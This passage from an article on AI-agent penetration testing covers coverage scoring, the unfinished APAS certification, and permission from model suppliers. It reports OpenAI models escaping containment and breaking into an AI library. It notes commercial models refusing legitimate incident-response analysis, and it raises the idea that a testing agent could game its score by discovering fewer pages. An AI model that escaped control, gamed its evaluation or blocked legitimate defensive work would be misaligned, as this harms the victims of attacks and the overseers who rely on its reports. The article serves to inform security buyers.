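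For higher claims, the evaluator also measures coverage against a list of systems that doesn't come only from the agent. Suppose the shop's website has 50 pages, and the agent discovers 30 and tests 27. It has tested 90% of the pages it knows about but only 54% of the website. Without an outside list, an agent could improve its score by discovering fewer pages. For the highest claims, the evaluator must also direct or extend the search, because the client's own inventory may be incomplete too. If the agent finds nothing, the report must still list what it tested, what it missed and what limited it. The shop in the earlier example would have learned about the failed test account from such a list.

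Nobody can be APAS certified yet. The Alliance published the core text on 4 November 2026, but certification also requires an evaluator's guide, a registry of profiles and a certificate format, none of which had appeared by then. The core text also does not cover continuous testing, so a vendor whose agent tests continuously would have to make a separate claim for each bounded test. Buyers can already use the rules as a list of questions, but they should treat any claim to be "APAS certified" as false until the other documents exist.

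### Permission from the model's supplier

The shop's signature on the contract doesn't oblige the model's supplier to help. Anyone can claim to be an authorised tester, and the supplier's misuse filters check only the text of a request, so they can't verify the contract behind it.

When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's models, it had to submit large amounts of real attack code for analysis, and the commercial models it first tried refused. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reports the company's complaint that the attacker was bound by no usage policy while its own investigators were blocked. Hugging Face then used GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model that it could run on its own servers, to review more than 17,000 actions. Hugging Face distributes open models, so it benefits from a comparison that favours them over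 commercial ones, but the refusals were still an obstacle during an emergency.

Suppliers rely mainly on verified-access programmes, such as OpenAI's for approved security users. Vetting confirms who the user is, which is better than trusting whatever they type, but it doesn't show whether the owner of a particular target has agreed to a test. The testing firm still has to check ownership each time. Suppliers and vendors also have a legal reason to be careful, because UK law makes it an offence to supply a program believing that it is likely to be used for computer crime.

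Vetting also takes time that the victim of a break-in doesn't have. A company that expects to investigate attacks with AI should get approved beforehand or keep an open model ready on its own machines. Running the model locally also keeps stolen passwords in the logs inside the company. Before a penetration test, the shop should ask which model the agent uses and whether the model's supplier permits the attack phase. It should also ask what happens if the supplier cuts off access halfway through, because someone will still have to remove the test accounts the agent created.
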